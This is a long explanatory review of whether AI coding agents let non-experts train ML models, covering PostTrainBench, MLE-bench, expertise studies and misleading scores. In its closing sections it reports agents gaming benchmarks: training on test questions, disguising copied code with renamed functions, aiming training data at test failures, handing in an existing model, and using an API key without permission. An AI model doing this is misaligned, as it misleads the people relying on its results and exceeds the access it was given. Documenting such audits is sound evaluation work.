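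The agent's first plan was far too ambitious, and training hit a time limit after nearly six hours with 38% of the planned steps done. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and finished a shorter run. The new model then failed to load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file and measured a score of 28.7%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in language model fees, plus up to about $30 for the GPU.

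An experienced engineer would have estimated the training time in the first few minutes. The agent wasted more than half of its budget, but it recovered by itself from both failures, the first of which would probably have left a dermatologist stuck.

### How the score works

PostTrainBench combines the seven benchmarks into a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap in scores between the base models and the official instruction-tuned versions released by the models' developers. A point therefore counts for more on a benchmark where official post-training raised scores only a little.

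Under this formula, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points. The total is therefore 7.5 (the base models' score) plus 43.6 times the average share of the gap that the agent has closed.

The scores in the table are percentages, averaged over the four base models. "With examples" means the researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt and did no training (few-shot prompting). The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later study that used the same seven benchmarks and weights.

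| Benchmark | Weight | Base models | With examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (medical dialogue) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
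| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The base models score low partly because they often answer in the wrong format. They average 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would get 25%. An agent can therefore gain many points by teaching a model to format its answers correctly, without teaching it any science.

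### The results of March 2026

In the March 2026 paper, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its own models. It scored 23.2%, which was three times the base models' score and less than half the official models' score. By the formula above, it closed about 36% of the gap.

Few-shot prompting is a more demanding comparison. It reached 18.1% without any training, and only five agents averaged more than that. Opus 4.6's lead of 5.1 points over this baseline came entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of autonomous work on an expensive processor produced models that did slightly worse than untrained models with a few examples in the prompt, although the trained models mostly had to answer without examples.

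In function calling, a language model reads a request and the specification of a software function, then has to write the exact command that carries out the request. The format is strict, and the base models almost always get it wrong. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. On GPQA, a model trained by one agent scored 33%, slightly above official Gemma's 31%.

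These wins are evidence that an agent can choose data and a training method well enough to beat a professional product on a narrow task. The 89% figure warrants some caution because the same agent trained on test questions in several other function-calling runs, though the judge is meant to catch such cases.

### Why the official models are a poor yardstick

The agent's 23.2% and the official models' 51.1% are not a fair comparison of AI and human engineers, because the two sides had different resources and goals. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, as Rank and colleagues point out, and teams of specialists refine it over many attempts. The agent has one GPU for ten hours. For this reason, a spring 2026 copy of PostTrainBench's leaderboard page describes the official models as "not directly comparable", though the benchmark still includes them as a reference point.

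The comparison favours the agents because their goal is narrower. Google needed one model that could chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests. An agent in the test produces a separate model for each benchmark, so the test compares 28 specialised models with four general ones. The agent is not penalised if a model that is excellent at function calling can no longer hold a conversation.

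The difference in resources makes the agents look worse than they are, while the difference in goals makes them look better, and nobody knows how far these effects cancel out. Researchers could find out by giving human engineers the same base models, one GPU and ten hours, then repeating the test with people who have never trained a model. PostTrainBench has no such human comparison, so it can't show how an agent compares with an expert working under the same conditions.

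### Luck, persistence and the harness

Results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some attempts went very well while others nearly failed. Researchers can repeat a run three times and report the mean, but a novice who runs an agent once may not know whether the result is good.

Many agents also stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours. For a given harness, longer runs tended to score higher, although Opus 4.5 gained little after about five hours. In April 2026 the leaderboard added "Reprompted" entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped before the time was up. This person supplied no machine learning knowledge, so a non-expert could have done the same. In this respect, these runs are closer to non-expert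 direction than the fully unattended runs are.

The choice of general-purpose harness can also affect scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 7.7%, which is hardly better than no training, in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. For Opus 4.5, the choice made almost no difference. A non-expert who picks an unsuitable harness may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the job.

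### How far the scores have risen

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Opus 4.6 then reached 23.2%, and the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best result of 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* lists 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.9% for Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its figures for two agents from the March paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, differ from the originals by about one point, far less than scores have risen since then.

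The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained did better than few-shot prompting on all seven benchmarks, and their HumanEval score of 64.0% is twice the few-shot score. Rank and colleagues had predicted that reaching about 30% would be relatively easy, because better formatting and instruction following would be enough, and that getting from there to the level of the official models would be much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol has closed about 66% of the gap. Its models did worst in competition mathematics, averaging 7.5% on AIME 2025, or about two of the 30 problems.

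The study's own system scored highest in *TrainExplorer*, at 39.0%. It uses the language model GLM-5.2 in a harness built for post-training, with a library of more than 300 research papers. The same model in Claude Code scored 31.7%, so some of the expertise evidently came from the harness.

The totals also depend on which tests they include, and removing one changes the weights of the rest. With the same trained models, GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2% would become 44.6% without AIME 2025 and 31.5% without function calling. The official models' score would also change, so totals are comparable only if they cover the same tests.

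### Building systems that learn by acting

In reinforcement learning, an unattended agent may have to design what the program being trained observes and what earns it a reward, as well as the training itself. *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that does this. One AI agent, the generator, designs and trains a second program, such as a controller for a simulated robot. The user supplies a task description and the simulator's code.

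The generator first works on the task's formal description, which specialists call a Markov decision process. It has five parts, written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of situations, or states, that the program can observe.
- A is the set of actions it can take.
- P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another.
- R is the reward.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

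The simulator determines P. The generator rewrites the other main components, S, A and R, as small pieces of code that sit between the simulator and the learning program. This code might combine several sensor readings into one, or add a reward for keeping a walking robot upright. If the code crashes, the system returns the error message to the language model for another attempt. If it works, the system trains a controller, summarises how training went, and prompts the language model for improvements, keeping the best version.

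In a second stage, the system chooses a learning algorithm, the shape of the neural network and the training settings, and again revises them after each training run. On most tasks, it had up to five rounds per stage. The language model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on walking robots, simulated driving, cooperative games and battles from the video game StarCraft II. They compared it with each simulator's original design and the default settings of a standard software library. In the abstract, they claim an advantage "across all tasks" and improvements of up to 55%, but the detailed results are more mixed.

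The 55% gain comes from a four-legged robot called Ant, whose score with the algorithm TD3 rose from 3,853.8 to 5,981.4. However, the paper's comparison of software libraries lists a score of 4,822.9 for the same library, robot and algorithm. Measured from that score, the gain would be 24%. With another algorithm, SAC, *Agent²* scored 4,372.1 on Ant, about a quarter below the 5,850.2 that a different library reached with its own settings, though Wei and colleagues call the result marginally weaker.

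The largest improvement was for a simulated humanoid, from 547.8 to 5,425.5, but the default settings were unsuitable for this task and another library already scored 5,189.5. Correcting bad defaults helps a novice, who might not recognise them, but it doesn't show that the system can match a specialist who has tuned the settings for the task. On most tasks, the system could also train up to ten times and keep the best result.

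The StarCraft results are easier to interpret because the measure is the trained team's win rate, which a redesigned reward can't inflate. The win rate rose from 77% to 94% in one scenario, from 82% to 85% in another, and from 17% to 23% in the hardest, where the team still lost more than three battles out of four.

For a non-expert, the main obstacle is the simulator. Someone training a driver for an existing racing game may have one, but a warehouse manager who wants a program to route forklifts probably doesn't. *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that removes the need to supply one. It takes an ordinary description of the task, turns it into a Markov decision process, writes the simulator and trains the policy. On standard control problems and the paper's own tasks, the system was more successful at producing policies than a single leading language model, and a version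 built on smaller models came close to the performance of much larger ones.

However, the agent can get the simulator wrong. If it misunderstands how forklifts block one another, it can train a driver that scores well in the simulator but is unsuited to the real warehouse. Je-Gal and colleagues address this with a case study in which the generated environment preserved the best solution to the original task. This one case suggests the method can work, but a user with a new task would still have to check the simulator against the real warehouse, which the manager is better placed to do than a machine learning engineer.

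### Kaggle competitions as a test of agents

The dermatologist's classifier is more like the tasks in MLE-bench, which come from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. An agent receives the description and the public data, then has to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. It can test its ideas on data it sets aside itself, but the final score depends on hidden labels. The agent can't see these labels while it chooses between versions, so MLE-bench is a cleaner held-out test than PostTrainBench.

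The usual measure is the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal on Kaggle. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 result of up to 47% over the 75 competitions, for an agent with an elaborate harness. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions. Each attempt could last 12 hours on one H200, a newer version of the H100. The two sets of competitions differ, so the rates don't measure progress from one year to the next.

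| Language model | Medal rate in the study's own harness | Medal rate in a general coding harness | Better than the median human, own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% | 90.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% | 81.8% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 62.1% |

With 22 competitions, each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points of a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by a single medal in the first column, so the order of the leading models means very little. Several language models can now win medals in about three-quarters of these competitions without help. In the study's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol would have won gold in 13 of the 22.

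The last two rows concern MLExpert, which is Qwen3.6-35B after further training on other Kaggle competitions and scientific tasks. Du and colleagues excluded tasks that overlapped with the test. They first trained the model on successful work by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on whether its code ran, whether its submission improved and which medal it would have earned. The training almost doubled its medal rate, and most of the improvement remained when it worked in Claude Code instead of the special harness. A fairly small model had therefore learned much of the practical skill that a novice director lacks.

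A medal measures expertise less directly than it appears to, though. The competitions are old, and participants often publish their winning methods, so the language models may have been trained on them. The human competitors also had older tools, so beating the median entry from several years ago is a weaker achievement than beating a specialist who has today's pretrained networks and software.

Before a Kaggle competition starts, the organisers decide what the model should predict, collect and label examples, choose the metric and keep the test data separate. An agent that wins a medal in a skin lesion competition has shown that it can build a model very well once this work is done. A dermatologist with a folder of unsorted photographs would still have to do this work first.

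### Given metrics, small models and known methods

All of these tests suit trial and error. PostTrainBench provides a program that returns the score, Kaggle competitions publish their metric in advance, and the StarCraft simulator shows who won. An agent can therefore use the same loop as autoresearch, but the loop works only to the extent that the number measures what someone wants.

Small models make it practical for an agent to train repeatedly. The largest models in PostTrainBench have 4 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on a single RTX 4090 (a graphics card for home computers), and each MLE-bench Lite attempt used one GPU. The agent that misjudged its training time on HumanEval lost six hours and still had time to try again. A similar mistake in a training run that occupies thousands of processors for weeks would be very expensive, and an agent couldn't find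 the right settings by trial and error.

The agents also relied on methods other people had invented. In the March results for PostTrainBench, every agent mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers. They often wrote several versions of a training script, sometimes up to ten, but changed the data and settings far more than the method. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with GRPO, the method in Lütke's earlier script. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Rank and colleagues think catching up with the official models will probably require more reinforcement learning, training on the output of stronger models, or even new post-training methods.

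The agents' reliance on known methods does not hold the dermatologist back, because her classifier needs only a small network and a standard technique, both well within what the agents have shown they can handle. But she has no script that returns the right score and no organiser who has held back a clean set of labels. None of these tests measures whether an agent would notice that accuracy is the wrong metric for a rare cancer, or that photographs of the same patient are in both the training and test sets.

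## How much the director's expertise changes the result

Suppose the dermatologist and a machine learning engineer each direct the same agent to build a melanoma classifier, with the same photographs and the same amount of computing time. The value of the engineer's expertise is the difference between the scores the two can expect on a held-out test:

V = E[S | expert] − E[S | novice]

Here S is the held-out score, and E[S | expert] is its average over many experts and many runs. The AI (the language model and its harness), the data and the compute are the same in both terms. If V is 0.01 in AUC, the dermatologist loses little by working without an engineer, but she should find one if V is 0.10.

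The definition uses averages because luck strongly affects the results. On PostTrainBench, one agent's function-calling scores varied so much between runs that a novice could easily beat an expert in a single comparison. "The same data" means that both directors start from the same files and can look for more. What they do next, such as removing duplicates, counts as direction because excluding it would leave out much of what an expert contributes.

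Success stories can't measure V, because each one gives at best one of the two results needed to calculate it. Lütke's overnight run produced a model that scored 19% higher than his previous one. His lack of machine learning training made no difference if a specialist with the same agent and the same night would also have gained about 19%, but a large difference if the specialist would have gained 40%. Nobody ran that comparison. Averaging the published stories wouldn't help either, because people rarely publish failed runs. The unattended tests also can't measure V, because they vary the agent and keep the same expert-written prompt.

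### Four requests for a melanoma classifier

In their melanoma experiment, Richter and colleagues deliberately varied the director's expertise, but only by changing the wording of the request. The first of the four versions was a dermatologist's plain request for a classifier, and each later version added a more technical instruction about fairness.

The researchers gave the requests to two agents, AIDE and MLZero. AIDE, an early leader on MLE-bench, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. MLZero, from Amazon, combines GPT-4.1 with the AutoML library AutoGluon. Each agent worked on each request seven times, for a total of 56 runs. A run could take up to 20 steps of up to an hour each on an A100, a processor one generation older than the H100. The agents trained their models on Fitzpatrick17k, whose columns the researchers had renamed and shuffled to make memorised solutions less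 useful. The researchers scored the models on the separate collection of 656 images, using overall AUC and the gap in AUC between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results.

| What the request added | Programs written by AIDE | Programs written by MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about fairness | None used the skin-tone labels | About half used skin tone as an input, but none tried to improve fairness |
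| "Be fair towards skin tone" | None used the skin-tone labels | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
| The AUC gap between light and dark skin should be minimal, without compromising overall performance | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | Much the same, though 2 also reported AUC for each group |
| Suggested techniques: filtering, upsampling (repeating examples from small groups) and group reweighting | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted the skin-tone groups |

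More expert wording clearly changed the code, especially AIDE's, but it did not make the models measurably fairer. A polite request for fairness had no visible effect on AIDE's programs, while all of them addressed fairness when given a list of techniques. Most of AIDE's interventions gave more weight to images from the less common skin-tone groups. In both agents' reweighted models, the AUC for the darkest skin was often close to chance. Reweighting makes errors on a group count for more during training, but it doesn't give the model a feature that separates malignant from benign lesions in that group.

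The pipelines written by human experts did better than the agents' pipelines on both measures. All the agents' pipelines also scored at least ten points lower in AUC than a panel of three dermatologists who classified the images by eye. The fairest expert pipeline used cleaned data and a checkpoint chosen partly for fairness, and none of the four requests mentioned either step. Expertise seems to have mattered a lot in this task, but the few lines of expert wording in the requests left out the useful part of it. V still can't be calculated from this comparison, because the human experts worked without the agents.

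The agent received only one message in the experiment, which therefore tested the wording of the prompt but not later corrections or the decision to accept the result. An expert engineer who saw that the model did no better than chance on dark skin would have told the agent to try something else, perhaps a different pretrained network or more images. The prompts also differed only in what they said about fairness. A prompt that told the agent to remove duplicates or choose the checkpoint differently might have raised the AUC.

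Richter and colleagues call their results preliminary. They wrote all four requests themselves, so no real dermatologist or engineer took part. They tested only one task, and with seven runs per request and widely scattered results, they could have missed a modest improvement. The language models date from the spring of 2025 and are several generations old. The finding that expert wording didn't help may not hold for a current agent, which might test whether its reweighting had worked and try something else if it hadn't.

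### Studies that compare users

Researchers have also compared people of different skill who use the same AI, though for ordinary programming rather than machine learning. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game based on tic-tac-toe in 50 minutes. About half, chosen at random, worked with an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Before starting, all the students took a 12-question quiz on web programming.

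Students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games when they used the chatbot, but quiz scores made no detectable difference among agent users because nearly all of them did well. V was therefore close to zero on the game score for this task and this range of people. More skilled students still understood the finished code better, whichever tool they had used.

The result doesn't easily apply to the dermatologist. The weakest participant was still a computer science student, and the participants averaged more than five years of coding experience. The task was also easy for the agent, so an expert had little room to do better. Most importantly, the instructions listed every requirement of the game, including the centring of the page.

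How complete the instructions are may matter more than who gives them. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that AI-written code had fewer failures when the specification stated all the constraints. Specifications that added structure but left out some constraints did about as well as unstructured ones. Participants' ratings of their own Python skill and their familiarity with language models didn't explain the differences. This finding may help novices less in machine learning, where the important constraints are often ones they have never heard of. For example, a doctor who doesn't know about leakage won't specify that all photographs of one patient must stay on the same side of the train-test split.

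A data science competition gives some support to this worry. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes challenges set in particular industries and fields, using realistic synthetic data, and finds that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The human data scientists diagnosed failing models, designed features from their knowledge of the field, and judged which models would generalise. Adding an expert to an agent therefore helped, but the competition doesn't show how much of that benefit a novice who knew the field well would have brought. Such a novice may be well placed to design features.

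### Expertise written into the harness

Experts can also write their advice into the harness. Researchers can measure the effect by running the same language model on the same tasks with and without the expert material. This comparison is available for two systems on PostTrainBench. The difference indicates how much machine learning know-how the agent was missing, but it isn't V, because no director, expert or non-expert, takes part.

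| Language model and general harness | Score alone | Score with expert material | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 (AutoTrainess) | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 (AutoTrainess) | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 (AutoTrainess) | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | 39.0 (TrainExplorer) | 7.3 |

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned the habits of experienced engineers into written workflows for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. Many of the rules target beginners' mistakes. The agent must check how the benchmark presents its questions before it formats any training data, and do a short trial run before a long one. It must not treat a falling training loss as proof of success. To compare two checkpoints, it must use at least 32 test questions or 5% of the benchmark, whichever is more.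 After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format.

For GPT-5.4 in Codex, about nine-tenths of the gain from expert workflows came from two of the seven benchmarks. Scores rose from 74.0% to 96.8% on function calling and from 21.7% to 29.2% on GPQA, a science test. Programming scores didn't improve, and competition mathematics scores stayed near zero. The workflows therefore helped most where answer format matters a lot, but they didn't give the agent a way to teach a small model harder reasoning.

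Besides machine learning knowledge, the package includes instructions that the agent must keep working until it reaches an explicit target, or indefinitely if there is no target. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persistence, which a novice could also ask for.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They give GPT-5.4 in plain Codex a score of 23.2, while *TrainExplorer* lists the same combination at 19.0, from the benchmark's public results. That 4.2-point gap is larger than the 3.7 points that the workflows added. When Yu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, in tests on a single base model, three of the four reduced versions scored lower than the agent with no expert material. Either the parts depend heavily on one another, or the scores vary by several points by chance.

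In *TrainExplorer*, a planning agent first searches the index of a library of research papers, reads the entries that suit the task, and lists possible ways to obtain data and train the model. Three other agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change, another writes and runs it, and the third compares the new model with the one it came from, answer by answer. Each experiment changes only one component, so the agents can tell what caused an improvement. A plain agent often changes the data and the training settings together and then can't separate their effects.

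The library led the system to try more varied approaches. Between one training run and the next, the system switched to a different training objective or data source 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code with the same language model. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8 and plain Claude Code scored 33.0. Removing the library lowered the system's score to 32.5, while removing only the rule about single changes lowered it to 34.2. In this test, careful experimental method therefore brought no advantage unless the agent also had better ideas about what to try.

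Almost half of TrainExplorer's total gain over plain Claude Code came from function calling. On that task, plain Claude Code scored 94% with one base model and between 31% and 35% with the other three, while TrainExplorer scored at least 88% with all four. This reliability may matter more to a novice than a higher best score, since a novice may not recognise a bad run.

However, the library's papers come from seven domains that match the benchmark's seven tasks. The library is partly task-specific help, because someone chose the papers knowing which tasks the agent would face. The dermatologist would need a library on skin images, and the TrainExplorer paper acknowledges that specialised fields with little literature may get insufficient guidance.

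*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar effect. On three benchmarks, an agent working alone closed 48.6% of the gap between the untrained model and the official one. It closed 75.1% when it had a library of training recipes and known pitfalls, a journal of its experiments, and a second agent to diagnose each checkpoint. All of these systems leave the agent's language model unchanged, so the improvement shows that current agents still lack or fail to use practical knowledge that people can write down.

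### Two projects with expert directors

Some experts have also estimated how much time they spent directing an agent. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 implement and compare 26 published methods for turning a CT scanner's raw measurements into images. The agent wrote all the code and ran about 1,100 experiments in a loop modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch. It added 13 of the methods in two days. The researchers estimate that they spent a matter of hours on hands-on work for the methods and the comparison, assuming each code change took 7.5 minutes of a person's time.

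Converting the scan data took most of the human supervision. Hospital scanners circle the patient in a spiral, but the methods needed the data as flat slices. Making that conversion, and getting a physically correct baseline image at the end, took many rounds of correction. For this step, the directors mainly supplied knowledge of CT physics. This is knowledge of the problem rather than of machine learning, so a medical physicist who had never trained a network might have been able to supply it too. The dermatologist has no equivalent task, since her photographs are ready to view.

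Elsewhere in the project, the directors did use machine learning knowledge. They asked the agent to combine parts of the 26 methods into a very small one, an idea it hadn't produced itself. The researchers scored each method by the share of the baseline's error that it removed. On simulated breast scans, the agent worked alone for 20 experiments and stalled at about 0.50. Over the next 20, a person made mild suggestions about directions it hadn't tried, and the score rose to 0.62. Maier and colleagues credit the suggestions for the gain. They didn't let a second agent continue alone for the same 20 experiments, so some of the gain may reflect the extra time. It's also unclear how much expertise the suggestions required, since "try something quite different" might have produced some of the same improvement.

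The researchers' most valuable contribution may have been to question the test. The breast scans contained no noise, unlike real ones, so the researchers added a little and scored the trained models again. The score of the best method on clean scans fell from 0.89 to 0.00, and the ranking on clean scans predicted almost nothing about the ranking on noisy ones. After retraining on noisy scans, that method ranked first again. A director who simply accepted the highest score would have chosen a model that failed on slightly worse data, although the problem was easy to fix once someone had found it.

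The pattern was partly reversed in a Kaggle competition to translate 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets into English. *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks* (darragh, 2026) describes how a team of two came third out of 3,000. Between January and March 2026, darragh wrote no code and worked through Claude Code, sending 10,593 messages while the agent produced 266,631. These counts include other projects, but about 150 human messages a day is still far more than the single request Lütke made before bed.

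darragh relied heavily on another AI, Google's Gemini, for knowledge of Akkadian, using it for opinions on sign readings and to judge samples from new data sources without revealing where they came from. darragh decided which sources to trust, what quality to demand, when to retrain and what to try next. Without direction, the agent confidently made choices that looked reasonable but were wrong, such as using a text-matching tool 100 times slower than the alternative. The teammate, Raja Biswas, also used Claude Code, but for the specialist work of studying training dynamics and errors for the final improvements.

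The account is a self-report by one successful team, and the number of messages measures how much work the pair put in, not how much that work helped. Unattended agents already win medals in about three-quarters of the past competitions in MLE-bench Lite, so the team might have placed respectably with far fewer messages. But in a live competition in 2026, other entrants could use the same agents. Something beyond access to Claude Code put this team ahead of nearly all of them. The pair's judgement is a plausible explanation, as are their time and computing resources.

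### Does expertise matter less, or in different places?

Expertise may matter less as models improve. The students' quiz scores stopped predicting success once an agent wrote the code. In the same general harness, AutoTrainess's expert workflows raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by twice as much as the stronger GPT-5.4's, enough for the weaker model to match GPT-5.4 without the workflows. A newer model can also improve results more than the workflows do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2 on PostTrainBench in plain Codex, well above GPT-5.4 with the workflows.

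The trend isn't uniform, though. GLM-5.2 was much stronger than either model that Yu and colleagues tested, yet it gained 7.3 points from TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer and the system in Yu and colleagues' study supply different things, so we can't tell from these figures whether better models need less advice. The gain does show that a strong agent can still learn from experts.

The other reading is that expertise has moved from writing code to framing the task and checking the result. The CT researchers and the Kaggle team both describe this shift, but darragh goes too far in claiming that the agent could carry out decisions about data and strategy but "couldn't make them", since agents on PostTrainBench choose their own data and methods in every run. It is more defensible to say that agents make such decisions less well than a good specialist, especially when no score reveals the mistake.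 The evidence for this comes mostly from experts describing the importance of their own work, and none of them compared themselves with a novice.

Both readings can be true if they apply to different tasks. When someone has already fixed the goal, the data and a reliable score, an agent can correct many of its own errors, and V should shrink as models improve. But an agent that programs better doesn't remove the need for the director's judgement on tasks where the director has to decide what to measure and whether to believe the measurement. The noise in the CT scans is an example, because every score the agent saw on the clean data was correct.

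People can also add this kind of expertise to the harness over time. Over the eleven weeks, darragh wrote 681 lines of instructions, partly to stop the agent from repeating its mistakes, and the next user of such a file would need less experience to avoid them. For the dermatologist, a general rule such as "keep each patient's photographs together" could come with the product. She would still have to find the quirks of her own collection, such as a ruler beside the lesions that had already worried her colleagues. She might spot that more easily than an engineer, provided she knew that it could mislead a model.

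## Whether a non-expert can tell that the system works

The dermatologist asked for a program that recognises melanoma in her patients. If the agent reports 91% accuracy, she still doesn't know whether the program can do that, because many things can make a bad model look good. For example, the model could be detecting the rulers that appear beside suspicious lesions in photographs. An engineer could read the code behind the accuracy figure, but she can't, so she needs another way to tell whether to believe the figure.

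### How a good score can be wrong

Leakage gives a model some of the answers before the test. The lesions that appeared in both the training and test data of DermaMNIST are one example. Suppose a model's true accuracy on new cases is a, a share f of the test cases has leaked, and the model gets all the leaked ones right. Its measured accuracy is then:

a + f(1 − a)

A model that is right 80% of the time on new examples would score 85% if a quarter of the test examples had leaked into its training data and it got all of those right. Someone who sees only the test score can't tell that it is too high, because the leak has made the test itself unreliable.

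Leaks can also occur in the columns of a table. For their study of beginners, Detjen and colleagues planted faults in a public data set for predicting strokes. One was a column recording whether a patient was alive three months after the stroke. Only stroke patients have an entry, so a model can "predict" strokes by checking whether the column is empty, which is useless for a patient whose stroke hasn't happened yet. A doctor might notice this problem sooner than an engineer, but she would find another planted fault harder to spot, in which body mass index is missing only for people who had a stroke.

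A pretrained network may have already seen the test data. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, point out that the developers of many modern language models disclose only part of their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on a public test. Checking the network before fine-tuning may not reveal the problem either. In controlled experiments described in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers included test questions in a model's early training, which inflated its scores. The inflation almost disappeared after further training on 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of other text, but returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on data without the test questions. The dermatologist faces less of this risk than someone who relies on a public benchmark, provided nobody has published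 her photographs.

A score can also be too high without any leak, because the agent tried many versions and kept the best. Suppose an agent trains 100 models that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on the same 500 validation examples. Chance makes the scores differ. Their standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the truth, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

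If the models' errors are independent, the highest of 100 such scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. The top-scoring model will therefore appear to be about 84.5% accurate, 4.5 points above its true accuracy, even though it is no better than the other 99.

In practice the errors are correlated. Versions of a model usually share most of their training data and fail on many of the same difficult examples, so luck raises or lowers their scores together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected illusion is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half.

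| Models tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 82.9% |

A held-out test corrects for this luck. If the agent scores only the winner on 500 new examples, the expected result is 80% again, because luck on one set of examples doesn't carry over to another. A single result will still usually fall between about 76.5% and 83.5%. The new examples also can't be used to choose the model. If the agent scores all 100 models on them and keeps the best, they become a second validation set.

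Rare diseases make the problem much worse. If 5% of the 500 validation images show melanoma, sensitivity is measured on only 25 images. Among 100 models that each catch 80% of melanomas, with independent errors, there is a 94% chance that at least one catches at least 24 of the 25. The agent could then truthfully report a sensitivity of at least 96% on these images for a model that generally misses one melanoma in five.

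Leakage and lucky selection can happen even when everyone follows the rules, but reward hacking happens when the agent exploits a loophole. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that the most common loophole there is finding the solution on the internet.

### What agents have done

The rules of PostTrainBench, which gave agents ten hours to post-train a small language model, forbade training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues audited a group of newer agents and found 23 cases of suspected contamination across five agents. Twelve of these came from 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March results, and eight of those 12 were on the programming test HumanEval.

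| What the agent did | Example | What the model's user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test GPQA and repeated them ten times | Worse answers to new questions than the score suggests |
| Disguised the copying | Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of functions it had copied from HumanEval | The same |
| Aimed the training data at the test | Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote examples to match | Some loss on new requests |
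| Submitted an existing model | After its own attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 handed in the official Qwen3-1.7B | Nothing wrong, since the model works |
| Used an API key without permission | GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data through a paid OpenAI service | Possibly a bill |

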